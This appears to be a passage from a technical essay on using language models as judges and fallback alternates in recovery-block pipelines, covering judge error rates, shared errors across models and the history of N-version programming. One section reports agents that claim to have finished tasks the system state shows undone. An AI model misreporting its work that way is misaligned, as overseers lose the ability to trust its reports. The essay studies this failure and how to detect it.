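Unit tests only work on code. For prose, such as a briefing or a travel plan, teams often use a language model as a judge, which can read almost any output and apply criteria that nobody knows how to program. How often the judge passes a wrong result or fails a correct one depends on the task and the model that produced the output.

### What a judge receives and returns

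A judge's prompt contains at least the task and the output. Engineers may add a rubric, a reference answer or source documents. Some judges can also use tools, for example to run code or search the web.

With a reference answer, the judge only has to decide whether two answers match. Without one, it has to look for mistakes, often by solving the problem again. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, found this in judges working on mathematics, knowledge and reasoning questions. A judge whose own solution was wrong could then reject a correct answer. On hard problems, 39.1% of the false rejections they examined involved such a mistake. A fresh solution can also repeat the output's mistake, as the rewritten program did in the 1990 experiment, where it caught only 13 of 80 failures.

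The judges in Zhou and colleagues' study wrote out their reasoning and ended with "Correct" or "Incorrect". Other judges return a score, such as a mark out of five, and engineers choose a pass mark. A pairwise judge picks the better of two outputs, which isn't enough for a recovery block because the better one may still be unacceptable.

The block also needs a rule for when the judge gives no usable verdict. When a judge ran out of space before giving a verdict, Zhou and colleagues counted the reply as half an acceptance, which is reasonable for calculating averages. But a recovery block has to either accept or reject the output, and rejecting it is safer.

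### Choosing a pass mark

Suppose a judge gives 100 correct outputs and 100 wrong ones a score from 1 to 5. The counts in this table are invented:

| Lowest score that passes | Correct, accepted | Correct, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected | Accepted outputs that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99 | 1 | 80 | 20 | 55% |
| 3 | 95 | 5 | 55 | 45 | 63% |
| 4 | 85 | 15 | 30 | 70 | 74% |
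| 5 | 60 | 40 | 12 | 88 | 83% |

Raising the pass mark from 3 to 5 lowers the miss rate from 55% to 12% but raises the false rejection rate from 5% to 40%. The best setting depends on how many attempts the program can make and how much harm a silent error would do. The strictest setting still accepts 12 wrong outputs because the judge gave them full marks.

A pass threshold is useful only if the judge's scores are spread out. *trajectory-judge* (2026), a study of judges that look for faults in agents' runs, describes a small judge that used only four confidence values and gave 0.90 in 89% of cases. Moving the threshold past 0.90 would change almost nine in ten verdicts, while any other move would change very few.

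Changing the prompt can have a similar effect to changing the pass mark. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compares a basic prompt with more detailed ones. On one group of relatively clear items, judges using the basic prompt were too lenient 33 times and too strict 14 times. With the most detailed prompt, they were too lenient 20 times and too strict 139 times. A team that changes its judge's prompt therefore has to measure both error rates again.

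### How often judges are wrong

The judges in that comparison were correct about 96% of the time, but most of the items were easy. On the ambiguous items, roughly 8% of the total, their accuracy was between 62% and 66%, depending on the prompt. With the basic prompt, these items accounted for 359 of the 406 errors.

Two judges with similar accuracy can also make different kinds of mistake. At their default settings, GLM-5.3 made 59 errors and Claude Haiku 4.5 made 63, but 86% of GLM-5.3's errors were too lenient, compared with 54% of Claude Haiku 4.5's. GLM-5.3 therefore made about 51 lenient errors and Claude Haiku 4.5 about 34, so GLM-5.3 would let through about 50% more wrong outputs.

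Some studies report both error rates, or enough data to calculate them. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) collects results for judges of mathematics answers. *D3-Gym* (2026) compares GPT-5.2's verdicts with those of one human reviewer on 52 outputs from research tasks. The figures from *trajectory-judge* cover runs in which an agent used the wrong tool and runs with no fault.

| Study | Judge | Miss rate (*b*) | False rejection rate (*a*) |
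|---|---|---|---|
| *Checking the Checkers* | A language model | 33.6% | 16.2% |
| *Checking the Checkers* | AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model | 2.0% | 39.2% |
| *D3-Gym* | GPT-5.2 | 0% (0 of 21) | 13% (4 of 31) |
| *trajectory-judge* | A judge of the outcome only | 66% | 33% |
| *trajectory-judge* | A 14B model judging each step | 0% | 0% |
| *trajectory-judge* | An 8B model judging each step | 0% | 100% |

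*Checking the Checkers* concludes that model judges lean towards accepting outputs, although the reward model in the table is an exception. GPT-5.2's errors were also all false rejections, but 21 wrong outputs are too few to show that its miss rate is low. A judge that misses 13% of wrong outputs would catch all 21 about one time in twenty (0.87²¹).

The 8B judge caught every wrong tool because it flagged every run. In a recovery block it would reject every output, so the block would always take the error exit. For the same fault, the outcome judge flagged 34% of the faulty runs and 33% of the good ones, so a run it accepted was hardly more likely to be sound than any other. A judge makes the accepted outputs more accurate only if it accepts a larger share of correct outputs than of wrong ones, that is, if 1 − *a* is greater than *b*.

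### Agreement with people

Developers often validate a judge by measuring how often it agrees with people, but high agreement can hide a high miss rate. If 90% of a system's outputs are good, a judge that accepts everything will agree with a careful reviewer 90% of the time while missing every bad output.

Human preferences are an even less direct guide, because a person can prefer one answer to another without judging either to be correct. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as pairwise judges. Each picked the preferred answer in 91–93% of 400 pairs from the RewardBench benchmark, but the three averaged only 71% on 300 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. The RewardBench result also does not measure how often the judges would have accepted the worse answer if they had seen it alone.

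### The same judge on different mistakes

Zhou and colleagues measured how a judge's error rates depend on which model wrote the work it checks. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those written by Qwen3-32B, a much stronger model. The comparison used problems that every model had got wrong at least once, so the stronger model's errors were not simply on harder problems.

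Wrong solutions from weaker models are easier to catch, apparently because they contain more obvious mistakes, such as contradictions. A stronger model may overlook a case early on and then reason consistently from there, so its solution looks sound. Iyengar found the same pattern with unit tests, which passed a larger share of stronger models' wrong programs.

This change can remove most of a judge's value. Suppose the judge accepts 95% of correct solutions, and the weaker model is right 50% of the time and the stronger one 80%. With the miss rates above, keeping only the solutions the judge accepts raises the share that are correct from 50% to 75% for the weaker model, but only from 80% to 82% for the stronger one.

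Judges rejected correct solutions more often as problems became harder, but their miss rate showed no clear trend.

The source of the mistakes matters in other tasks too. *HALLMARK* (2026) tests models that check whether references are genuine. Three models caught between 66% and 73% of the fake references written by a language model, but at least 92% of those the researchers designed to be deceptive. A team that tested its checker only on the deceptive ones would greatly underestimate how many ordinary fabrications it misses. The 2.0% miss rate for AceMath-7B-RM may likewise be too optimistic, because the wrong answers in that test were artificially corrupted.

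### A model checking its own work

The model that produced the output is the easiest judge to add to a pipeline. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang, Chen and colleagues reported that models struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes made their answers worse. In their experiments the model revised its answer, which is riskier than only judging it, because a revision can replace a correct answer with a wrong one, while a mistaken rejection uses up one of the block's attempts.

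Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied judging on its own, with 37 models and nine sets of problems. They measured "verifier gain", the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. In the notation used here, that is

gain = *p*(1 − *a*)/*A* − *p*

Verifier gain estimates how much accuracy a program could gain by retrying until the judge accepts an answer. Lu and colleagues tested this estimate by running such loops, with up to ten attempts, for 144 pairs of models. Pairs with higher verifier gain improved more, and the estimate matched the actual improvement more closely as the number of attempts increased.

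Models gained least from judging their own answers, slightly more when another model from the same family judged them, and most when the judge came from a different family. Training models to reason widened the difference. After this training, Qwen models were more likely to accept their own wrong answers but judged other families' answers better.

Lu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models gain little from a separate self-check because they already check themselves while solving the problem. They searched the models' solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of outputs from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Such phrases are weak evidence of actual checking, but the explanation fits the results, since a second check by the same model would probably miss the same errors as the first.

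More recent evidence on revision without feedback is mixed. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) reports that Phi-4-reasoning improved from 74.0% to 78.3% on a set of causal reasoning questions after revising its answers, though it does not claim that the improvement is statistically established. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) gives small models the easier task of repairing their reasoning after being told the right answer. Longer reasoning still tended to go with lower accuracy, including in models trained to reason.

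Outside feedback changes the task by giving the model information it did not have. For example, the models in Zhong and colleagues' experiment solved slightly more ordinary tasks when they could resubmit code after seeing test results. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) points out that such improvements do not show that a model can recognise its own mistakes. In recovery-block terms, the tests detected the errors and the model only supplied another attempt.

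### Judges that resemble the producer

A judge from another developer may still have the same blind spots as the producer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure of how similar two models' mistakes are. The measure builds on error consistency, an older measure that corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone.

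Suppose two models each answer 90% of questions correctly. If their mistakes were independent, both would be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so their results would match on 82%. If the results actually match on 91%, the models have covered half the distance from 82% to 100%, and their error consistency is 0.5:

(0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5

Goel and colleagues' measure, CAPA, adds two refinements. It counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. It also uses the probability each model assigns to every option, so a near tie counts differently from a confident choice. A score of zero means the models agree no more than independent models with the same accuracy would.

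They then had nine judges mark free-text answers from other models without an answer key. Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this correlation is legitimate, because accurate judges tend to resemble accurate models, which deserve higher scores. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlations were between 0.35 and 0.65.

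In one of their examples, Qwen2.5-72B, acting as the judge, marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B was right only 41% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 51%. The judge ranked the two models in the wrong order and scored both much higher than their multiple-choice accuracy.

These results are correlations, and Goel and colleagues could not make a judge less similar to a producer without also changing the judge's ability. Lu and colleagues found the same pattern when they measured similarity differently, by comparing the text of the models' solutions. The more alike the solutions were, the more often the judge accepted wrong answers.

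Choosing a dissimilar judge may also be getting harder. Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Similarity increased only slightly on harder questions, so question difficulty does not seem to explain the trend.

### Using several judges

A second judge might catch a mistake that the first one misses. Suppose a recovery block requires two judges to accept an output, and each judge misses 30% of bad outputs and rejects 10% of good ones. If their errors are independent, together they miss 9% of bad outputs (0.3 × 0.3) and reject 19% of good ones (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). If they always make the same mistakes, the rates stay at 30% and 10%.

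Real judges fall somewhere between the two. *HALLMARK* compares the verdicts of Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.2 on 1,119 references, and both models were wrong on 274 of them. If they had made the same combined number of mistakes independently, they would both have been wrong on at most about 134. When the two models agreed, they were wrong 31% of the time, mostly because both had rejected a genuine reference.

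Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent judges a panel is worth. If *k* judges have an average correlation *r* between their errors, the effective number is

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Kohli's nine judges came from seven model families and decided how pairs of sentences were logically related. The correlation between their errors was 0.391, so the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more similar judges could never raise that number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The best single judge did about as well as the majority vote on one dataset and better on two others.

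Even the panel's unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9% of the time. Equally accurate judges who erred independently would almost never have all been wrong together. The study used the majority opinion of 100 people as the correct answer, and people disagreed about many items, so some of the panel's "errors" may have been defensible.

The newest judges may be more likely to share errors. On RewardBench, the errors of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had a correlation of 0.56, compared with 0.20 among five small open-weight judges. Two of the frontier judges made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Hossain and colleagues added the five small judges, which made different mistakes, to a panel of six frontier ones, and this doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the small judges also made many more mistakes, and the mixed panel's majority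 vote was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less than the 93.3% for a panel of only GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5.

### Weighting judges by accuracy

Counting every vote equally ignores that some judges are better than others. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) introduces Weaver, which combines 33 judges and reward models and gives the more accurate ones more influence.

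Weaver estimates the judges' accuracy with very few labelled answers. If two judges make independent errors, how often they agree depends only on their error rates and the share of answers that are correct. Weaver estimates that share from a small labelled sample, records how often each pair of judges agrees, and finds the error rates that best fit all the pairs. It then calculates the probability that each answer is correct and selects the most probable one.

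The researchers generated 100 answers to each question with Llama 3.3 70B and compared ways of choosing one:

| Method | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond | MMLU College | MMLU Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the first answer | 78.0% | 42.9% | 82.6% | 69.9% |
| Take the most common answer | 83.0% | 47.4% | 84.1% | 74.4% |
| Have the model check its own answers | 78.1% | 43.1% | 82.0% | 69.5% |
| Average ten reward models equally | 75.4% | 41.3% | 88.1% | 71.4% |
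| Weaver | 93.4% | 72.1% | 94.9% | 90.2% |
| Always pick a correct answer if one exists | 98.6% | 81.0% | 96.0% | 92.0% |

On average, Weaver closed about four-fifths of the gap between the first answer and perfect selection. On two of the four benchmarks, the equal average was worse than taking the first answer, so Weaver's gain did not come just from using more judges. Self-checking made almost no difference, which agrees with the small gains Lu and colleagues measured.

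Weaver may perform less well in ordinary use. It assumes that the judges make independent errors, which the measurements by Kohli and by Hossain and colleagues contradict. If several judges share a blind spot, they will often agree, and the method can overestimate their accuracy as a result. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also grouped questions by the observed proportion of correct answers and fitted a separate model to each group. These proportions would not be available in deployment, so results that depend on the grouping are too optimistic. On GPQA Diamond, the result for Iyengar's combined score, which did badly on difficult science questions, was much closer to that of the equal average than to Weaver's.

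Weaver also differs from an acceptance test in that it always chooses one of the 100 answers, even if all of them are wrong. An engineer could set a pass mark on its estimated probability and reject everything below it, but the table does not show the error rates of such a test. Running 33 judges on 100 answers also takes a lot of computing, so the researchers trained a 400-million-parameter model to imitate Weaver. It kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy while using a tiny fraction of the computing.

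### Giving a judge better evidence

A judge can be wrong because it missed the mistake. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examines cases in which an agent claims to have finished a task but the system's state shows that it has not. In one benchmark, such claims made up 3% to 48% of failures, depending on the type of task. Judges were poor at catching them and appeared to rely on superficial signs, such as a confident closing message or the number of actions the agent had taken.

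If an agent reports that it has cancelled an order, looking up the order will show whether it was cancelled. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* recommends comparing such claims directly with the system's state when the stakes are high, and using small detectors, trained for the task, to decide which other runs need attention. The comparison often needs no judge, since a few lines of code can read the order's status.

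Extra evidence does not help every judge. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) varied what GPT-4o mini saw when it judged agents' work on websites. With both a screenshot and a text description of the page, 62.1% of the runs it accepted had succeeded. With neither, 60.7% had. GPT-4o mini is weak by current standards, and a better judge might make more use of the same evidence.

Breaking the decision into smaller questions, as a rubric does, can help, but only if the judge can answer them. In *trajectory-judge*, examining each step worked far better for the 14B model than looking only at the outcome, but the 8B model rejected everything.

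A team can also measure the judge against a sample of outputs labelled by people. Only the wrong outputs count towards the miss rate. To be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 5%, the team would need the judge to catch all the wrong outputs in a sample containing 59 of them (0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05). If one output in five is wrong, the team would have to label about 300 outputs. The sample has to come from the model and tasks in current use.

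Such a sample can also help a team choose between ways of combining judges, although it may not improve the result. Hossain and colleagues trained a program to choose a voting rule from 100 labelled examples. It chose a simple majority on each of eight sets of factual claims. They regard the program as a safeguard against an unsuitable rule.

### Is judging easier than producing?

People often justify model judges by arguing that recognising a good answer is easier than writing one. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) argues informally that a producer has to search through a huge number of possible answers, whereas a judge only has to assess the one it is given. The advantage should be even larger in creative work, where an answer must be both good and new.

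Checking an answer is clearly easier than producing one for some tasks, such as factoring a number. Lu and colleagues found larger verifier gains on Sudoku, logic puzzles and mathematics problems than on questions about science, social science and everyday facts. To check a claim that a treaty was signed in 1648, a judge without access to sources needs the same knowledge as the model that wrote it.

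Lu and colleagues put matrix multiplication in the second group, because a model that checks the product has to do the arithmetic again. A program can check whether *A* × *B* = *C* by multiplying both sides by a random list of numbers and comparing the results, which takes far less work than the original multiplication. So whether a task is easy to check can depend on whether the judge has a suitable tool.

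Evidence about facts is less settled. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which models were no better at judging answers to a set of factual questions than at producing them. In the paper's own experiments, models trained on invented facts were better at judging, but only at certain levels of exposure to the facts in training. The paper also cites work on other tasks in which models were better at producing answers than at judging them.

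Difficult problems can remove the advantage even in mathematics. Zhou and colleagues averaged the share of correct solutions that judges accepted and the share of wrong ones they rejected. Guessing would score 50% on this measure. The average levelled off at about 65% on hard mathematics problems, and judges that were better at solving problems did little better at judging them. The average was below 50% on hard reasoning questions in ordinary language.

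The argument is also about exact checks, which a judge of open-ended work does not perform. *Rubric Curriculum RL* accepts this and says that selecting outputs with an approximate judge raises their expected quality but does not guarantee that any of them is correct.

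## Does another attempt or another model count as an alternate?

In the original scheme, an alternate was a different program for the same job. Melliar-Smith expected later alternates to be less efficient than the primary and preferred them to be simpler. They could also do less, as in his sequence example, where the later alternates lose data and issue warnings about it.

A second call to the same language model is an alternate in a much weaker sense. It starts from the same saved state and must pass the same test, but its answer comes from the model that made the first mistake. Its usefulness depends on how often it succeeds on tasks that the first call got wrong. That rate can be far below the model's overall success rate. A different model's success rate on those tasks can also be far below its overall rate.

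### Separate programmers, shared mistakes

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested whether programmers who worked separately would make unrelated mistakes, as some software engineers had hoped. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a version of the radar program later used in the 1990 study of checks. Every version had to pass 200 random tests before being run on a million inputs. Six versions never failed, and most of the others rarely did. But two versions failed together on 551 inputs, and eight failed together on two inputs. This was far more overlap than chance would produce, and Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

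The result was a problem for N-version programming, because a majority vote gives no protection when most of the versions are wrong on the same input. Avižienis and several of his former students blamed the experiment's methods. They argued that a disciplined development process, like the one his group used at UCLA, would have removed most of the faults beforehand, and they cited a later UCLA study in which identical faults were rare.

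In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that they had followed the method Avižienis had published. Their versions failed on an average of 0.07% of inputs, a lower rate than in any UCLA experiment that reported failure rates. The later UCLA study had counted matching faults without testing whether programs failed on the same inputs, which can happen even when their faults differ. Its 64-page specification also prescribed algorithms, which left the programmers little room to differ. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics had since tested another set of programs and also rejected the assumption that versions fail independently.

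This reply is convincing on independence, which was all Knight and Leveson claimed to have tested. They did not show that a second version is useless. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) still found clear evidence that several versions can be more reliable than one, but no agreement about how much more reliable.

Eckhardt and Lee explained in 1985 that programs written separately can still fail together because some inputs are hard for everyone. Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, that each program has a 50% chance of failing on a hard input, and that no program fails on the rest. Each program then fails on 0.5% of all inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail on 0.0025% of inputs, but they both fail on 0.25%, 100 times as often.

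The general formula uses *θ*, the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on a particular input:

P(both fail) = (average of *θ*)² + variance of *θ*

The variance is zero only if all inputs are equally hard. In a recovery block, the primary's failure is a sign that the input is hard. The second program in the example has a 50% chance of failing on that input, although it fails on only 0.5% of inputs overall.

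Littlewood and Miller extended this model to programs written by different methods. *Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity* (2023) explains that an input that is hard for one method may be easy for another. Two programs can then fail together even less often than they would if their failures were independent. An alternate should therefore use a different method, not just have a different author.

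### The cost of a shared fault

Melliar-Smith simplified the problem by dividing errors into two groups. Random errors, with rate *f*, have nothing to do with the other alternates or the test. Systematic errors, with rate *F*, affect every alternate and the acceptance test too. For a single block in which errors are fairly rare, the rate of undetected errors is roughly

*bf* + *F*

If *f* is 9% and *F* is 1%, a program without a recovery block is wrong 10% of the time. A test that misses 10% of random errors reduces this to 1.9% (0.1 × 9% + 1%). More than half of the remaining errors come from shared faults, and even a test that caught every random error would leave an error rate of 1%.

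*F* does not include faults that the alternates share with one another but not with the acceptance test. These faults lead to the error exit, as in the model by Arlat and colleagues, because the test can still reject the results.

Melliar-Smith thought that testing would remove most random faults from flight-control software and leave mainly shared ones, so recovery blocks alone could not make it reliable enough. He expected recovery blocks to help new, lightly tested programs much more. A language model's answer resembles a new program because nobody has tested it before.

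Melliar-Smith recognised that many faults are only partly shared, but could not measure this. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) treats a language model's tendency to fail on a task as the sum of a part common to all models and a part specific to that model. If two models each fail on 10% of tasks and the common part accounts for half of the variation in this tendency, the second model fails on about 32% of the tasks that the first one fails.

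The alternates available to an agent pipeline differ in how much they share with the first call:

| Next alternate | What can differ | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same prompt | The random choice of words | The model's knowledge and habits, and the prompt |
| Same model, reworded prompt | The random choice of words and the phrasing | The model's knowledge and most of its habits |
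| Same model, with the test's complaint | Information about the failure | The model, its failed attempt and any mistake in the test |
| Different model | Training and design | Much of the training text, the prompt and usually the documents and tools |
| Simple program | The method | The specification and the input data |
| Person | Knowledge and method | The request and often the documents |

### Calling the same model again

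Another call helps when the first error was random. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) separates random error from lasting error in rough numerical estimates by 15 small models. A model's repeated answers to a question scattered almost independently around an average, but that average was often wrong, and more attempts would not correct it.

The averages of different models also tended to be wrong in the same direction on the same questions. Their errors had a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 with methods that give less weight to extreme cases. Mistakes in the answer key explained little of this correlation.

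Code shows a similar pattern. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had 12 models write solutions to 224 programming problems in five languages. They discarded programs that failed three basic tests, formed groups of three or five from the rest and took a majority vote within each group. Groups of five from the same model achieved only 24% of the improvement expected if failures were independent, while groups from at least two models achieved 44%.

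Even so, the same-model groups passed every test 94% of the time, compared with 91% for the mixed groups. This is probably because strong models contributed more of the programs that passed the basic tests. A team that replaces a strong model with a weaker one for variety may therefore lose more than it gains.

Majority votes also understate how useful another attempt can be in a recovery block, because a vote among five programs needs three to be correct, while a block with a good test needs only one.

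### Changing the wording

In *Data diversity*, Ammann and Knight (1988) proposed a "retry block", which runs a program, applies an acceptance test and, if the test fails, runs the same program again on a slightly altered input. Many bugs affect only unusual combinations of values, so a nearby input may avoid them. The change must not affect what counts as a correct answer. For example, if a program uses only the relative positions of points on a map, shifting all the points by the same distance is safe.

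An earlier version of Ammann and Knight's paper appears in *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis* (Knight, 1987), a progress report for NASA. They tried the idea on faulty programs from the 1986 experiment by moving each radar point a small distance in a random direction. Larger moves were more likely to avoid a fault, but the faults differed widely. They mapped the inputs around two of the faults and found solid patches on which the program always failed. Test points 0.2 apart were enough to map one patch, but the other was so small that the points had to be a millionth apart. A slight change to the input easily moves it out of the small patch but may leave it inside the large one.

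They used *Q* for the probability that an altered input fails, given that the original failed. With a perfect test and *n* retries, a program that fails with probability *p* has an expected failure rate of

*p* × (average of *Q*ⁿ)

Suppose a program fails on 2% of inputs, and *Q* is 0.1 for half of these failures and 0.9 for the other half. Three retries reduce the failure rate to 0.73%. If *Q* were 0.5 for every failure, which gives the same average, three retries would reduce the rate to 0.25%. As with hard tasks, most failures that remain after the first retry are ones that further retries are unlikely to fix.

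Rewording a prompt is the nearest equivalent for a language model. It may help if an ambiguous phrase caused the error, but it will not supply a fact the model lacks. Nogueira and colleagues tried a plain instruction, a request to reason step by step and a request for an unconventional solution. The choice of instruction hardly affected which tests the programs failed. Groups of five achieved 44% of the possible improvement with mixed instructions and 42% with the same instruction.

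This is not quite a retry block, because the problem description stayed the same. Restating the problem might produce more varied answers, but it could also change its meaning, so the acceptance test should check the result against the original request.

### Feeding the complaint back

Showing the model its failed attempt and the reason for the rejection makes the second attempt less independent but better informed. The original recovery-block scheme withheld this information. In the experiment on altered tests, such feedback slightly raised the share of ordinary tasks solved and the pass rate on impossible ones.

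A complaint is useful partly because agents often overlook errors that nobody points out. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) reports 1,920 trials in which six models used tools that sometimes failed. The agents treated the failure as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool reported an error, but in only 58.8% when it returned a wrong value in the correct format. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials where nothing had failed. Asking the agents to check after each call did not close the gap. An acceptance test that gives its reasons can turn a wrong value into a reported error.

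Knowing that something is wrong does not guarantee a better attempt. Knight's retry block worked without any diagnosis, and advice to an agent can do harm. *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) compared advice on how to recover from a tool failure with a neutral reminder. In the main experiment, the advice lowered success by 8.3 percentage points in one comparison and made little or no measurable difference in the other two. A revised version did better on six related tasks, with 161 successes in 192 planned runs compared with 142 for the neutral reminder. The improvement came from GPT-4o mini, an old and weak model. The stronger models already completed the tasks where recovery was possible.

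Feedback is most dangerous when the test is wrong. In the scooter example, the source check rejected a correct briefing because its deadline, 30 May 2027, did not appear in Article 6. If the retry prompt describes the date as unsupported, the model will probably remove it, and the owner will get a briefing with no deadline. A fresh attempt might also leave out the date, but its prompt would not include an instruction to do so.

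Returning the test's error message to the model makes sense when the message is specific and reliable, such as a report that a field is missing or a program does not compile. If the model has misinterpreted the whole task, deleting the attempt may be better, because the model may otherwise keep repairing an answer it should abandon. A pipeline can do both by allowing one repair and, if that fails, restoring the original state for a fresh attempt.

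### Calling a different model

A different model has different training, but how much its mistakes overlap with the first model's varies. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On another leaderboard with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance.

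Models from the same company or with the same basic design shared more of their mistakes. More accurate models also shared more mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports even closer agreement. When models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

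These results weaken the case for a vote or for a judge that shares the models' misconceptions. They matter less for a recovery block with an independent test, which needs the second model to be right when the first is wrong. Which wrong answers the models give makes no difference to it. For 98.4% of the legal questions, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly. Some of those answers were probably lucky guesses, but there was often a correct answer for a good test to find.

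In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the 1986 experiment with coding agents, so models and programmers can be compared on the same task. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 versions. They then tested the 48 versions that passed the 200 preliminary tests on a million more inputs. Two or more versions failed on the same input 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent.

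Most of the faulty versions contained the same geometric mistake. One condition in the specification is whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest circle has a radius of 5, but the one through all three has a radius of 13. A program with this mistake will report that the points do not fit inside a circle of radius 6, although they do.

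Changing the agent or the language often did not prevent the mistake. The 21 faulty versions form 210 pairs, and in 121 of these both versions failed on exactly the same inputs. This was true of 55% of the pairs from different agent systems and 65% of the pairs from the same system.

Combining versions still helped. Taking a majority vote in every possible group of three, Ron and colleagues reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million inputs. About 68% of the groups never failed. The rest failed on about 416 inputs on average, and none failed on more than 419, which suggests that nearly all of them had a majority with the same mistake. If a team builds only one system, its failure rate depends heavily on whether its versions share that mistake.

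It is hard to predict which models will fail together. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models failed on more distinctive sets of tests, which seems to conflict with Kim and colleagues' result. But Nogueira and colleagues measured whether two programs failed on the same tests, while Kim and colleagues measured whether two models gave the same wrong answer. The two studies also used different mixes of models and tasks.

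Choosing models from different families does not reliably make their errors independent either. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) reports that joint errors exceeded the level expected from independent models by 10.3 percentage points for models with a common training ancestry and by 11.6 for the others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting providers or families may overstate how diverse a system is. Two very different models can make the same mistake if they search the same faulty index or read the same broken sensor, a danger that *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) describes.

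The most direct way to compare candidates is to run each one on tasks the primary gets wrong. Suppose the primary fails on 200 of 1,000 tasks. Model B is right on 80% of all tasks but only 50 of those 200, while model C is right on 70% of all tasks and 90 of those 200. Model C is the better second alternate despite its lower overall score. The team should repeat the comparison when the primary or the alternate changes.

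### Letting the agent find its own backup

In a recovery block, programmers write the alternates in advance, and the block chooses the next one automatically. An agent often has to notice that its plan has failed and think of another. *Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 830 database questions and a library of 4,450 functions. Each question had at least two separate solutions, and the researchers could disable the first relevant function that the agent called. Agents using models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash could often identify a suitable function but struggled to switch to the other solution. Giving them a short list of functions made the task easier, but they still had trouble switching.

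Those models are now old, but *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* found a similar weakness in later trials. When a tool was missing, agents recovered in only 39.9% of trials, which should be compared with the 63.3% rate at which two runs without faults agreed. If a team already knows a second way to do a task, writing it into the pipeline is probably safer than relying on the agent to discover it.

Many pipelines do have a written list of backup models, but its purpose is to handle service failures. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTOPS07-BP01 Implement automated response and recovery mechanisms* recommends such a list. Its example switches from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3 Haiku, both older models, when the first is unavailable. It suggests cutting off a failing service after, for example, errors in half of the calls within 60 seconds or five timeouts in a row.

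These triggers detect a service that has stopped working, but they miss a fluent wrong answer that arrives on time. To catch wrong answers, a team has to add a test of the content and apply it to the backup model's output too. AWS also advises telling users when the backup provides lower-quality service, much as the later alternates in the sequence example warn about lost data.

### A simple alternate behind an unproven one

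The case for a recovery block may be strongest when the alternates are very unequal. Melliar-Smith describes a proposal from NASA staff for flight-control software. Engineers would first develop a simple control program and an acceptance test, and validate both at great expense, perhaps by mathematical proof. Later versions might give a smoother ride or use less fuel, but would be harder to validate. A new version could become the primary alternate, with the original program as the backup. If the test caught a bad result from the new version, the aircraft would fall back on the program that engineers already trusted.

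Lui Sha's Simplex architecture, which he described in 2001, applies a similar idea to control systems. A complex controller normally runs the equipment, and a simple, well-understood one takes over if the equipment nears a state the simple controller couldn't recover from. The check only has to trigger the switch early enough for the simple controller to recover, without establishing that each command from the complex controller is the best one.

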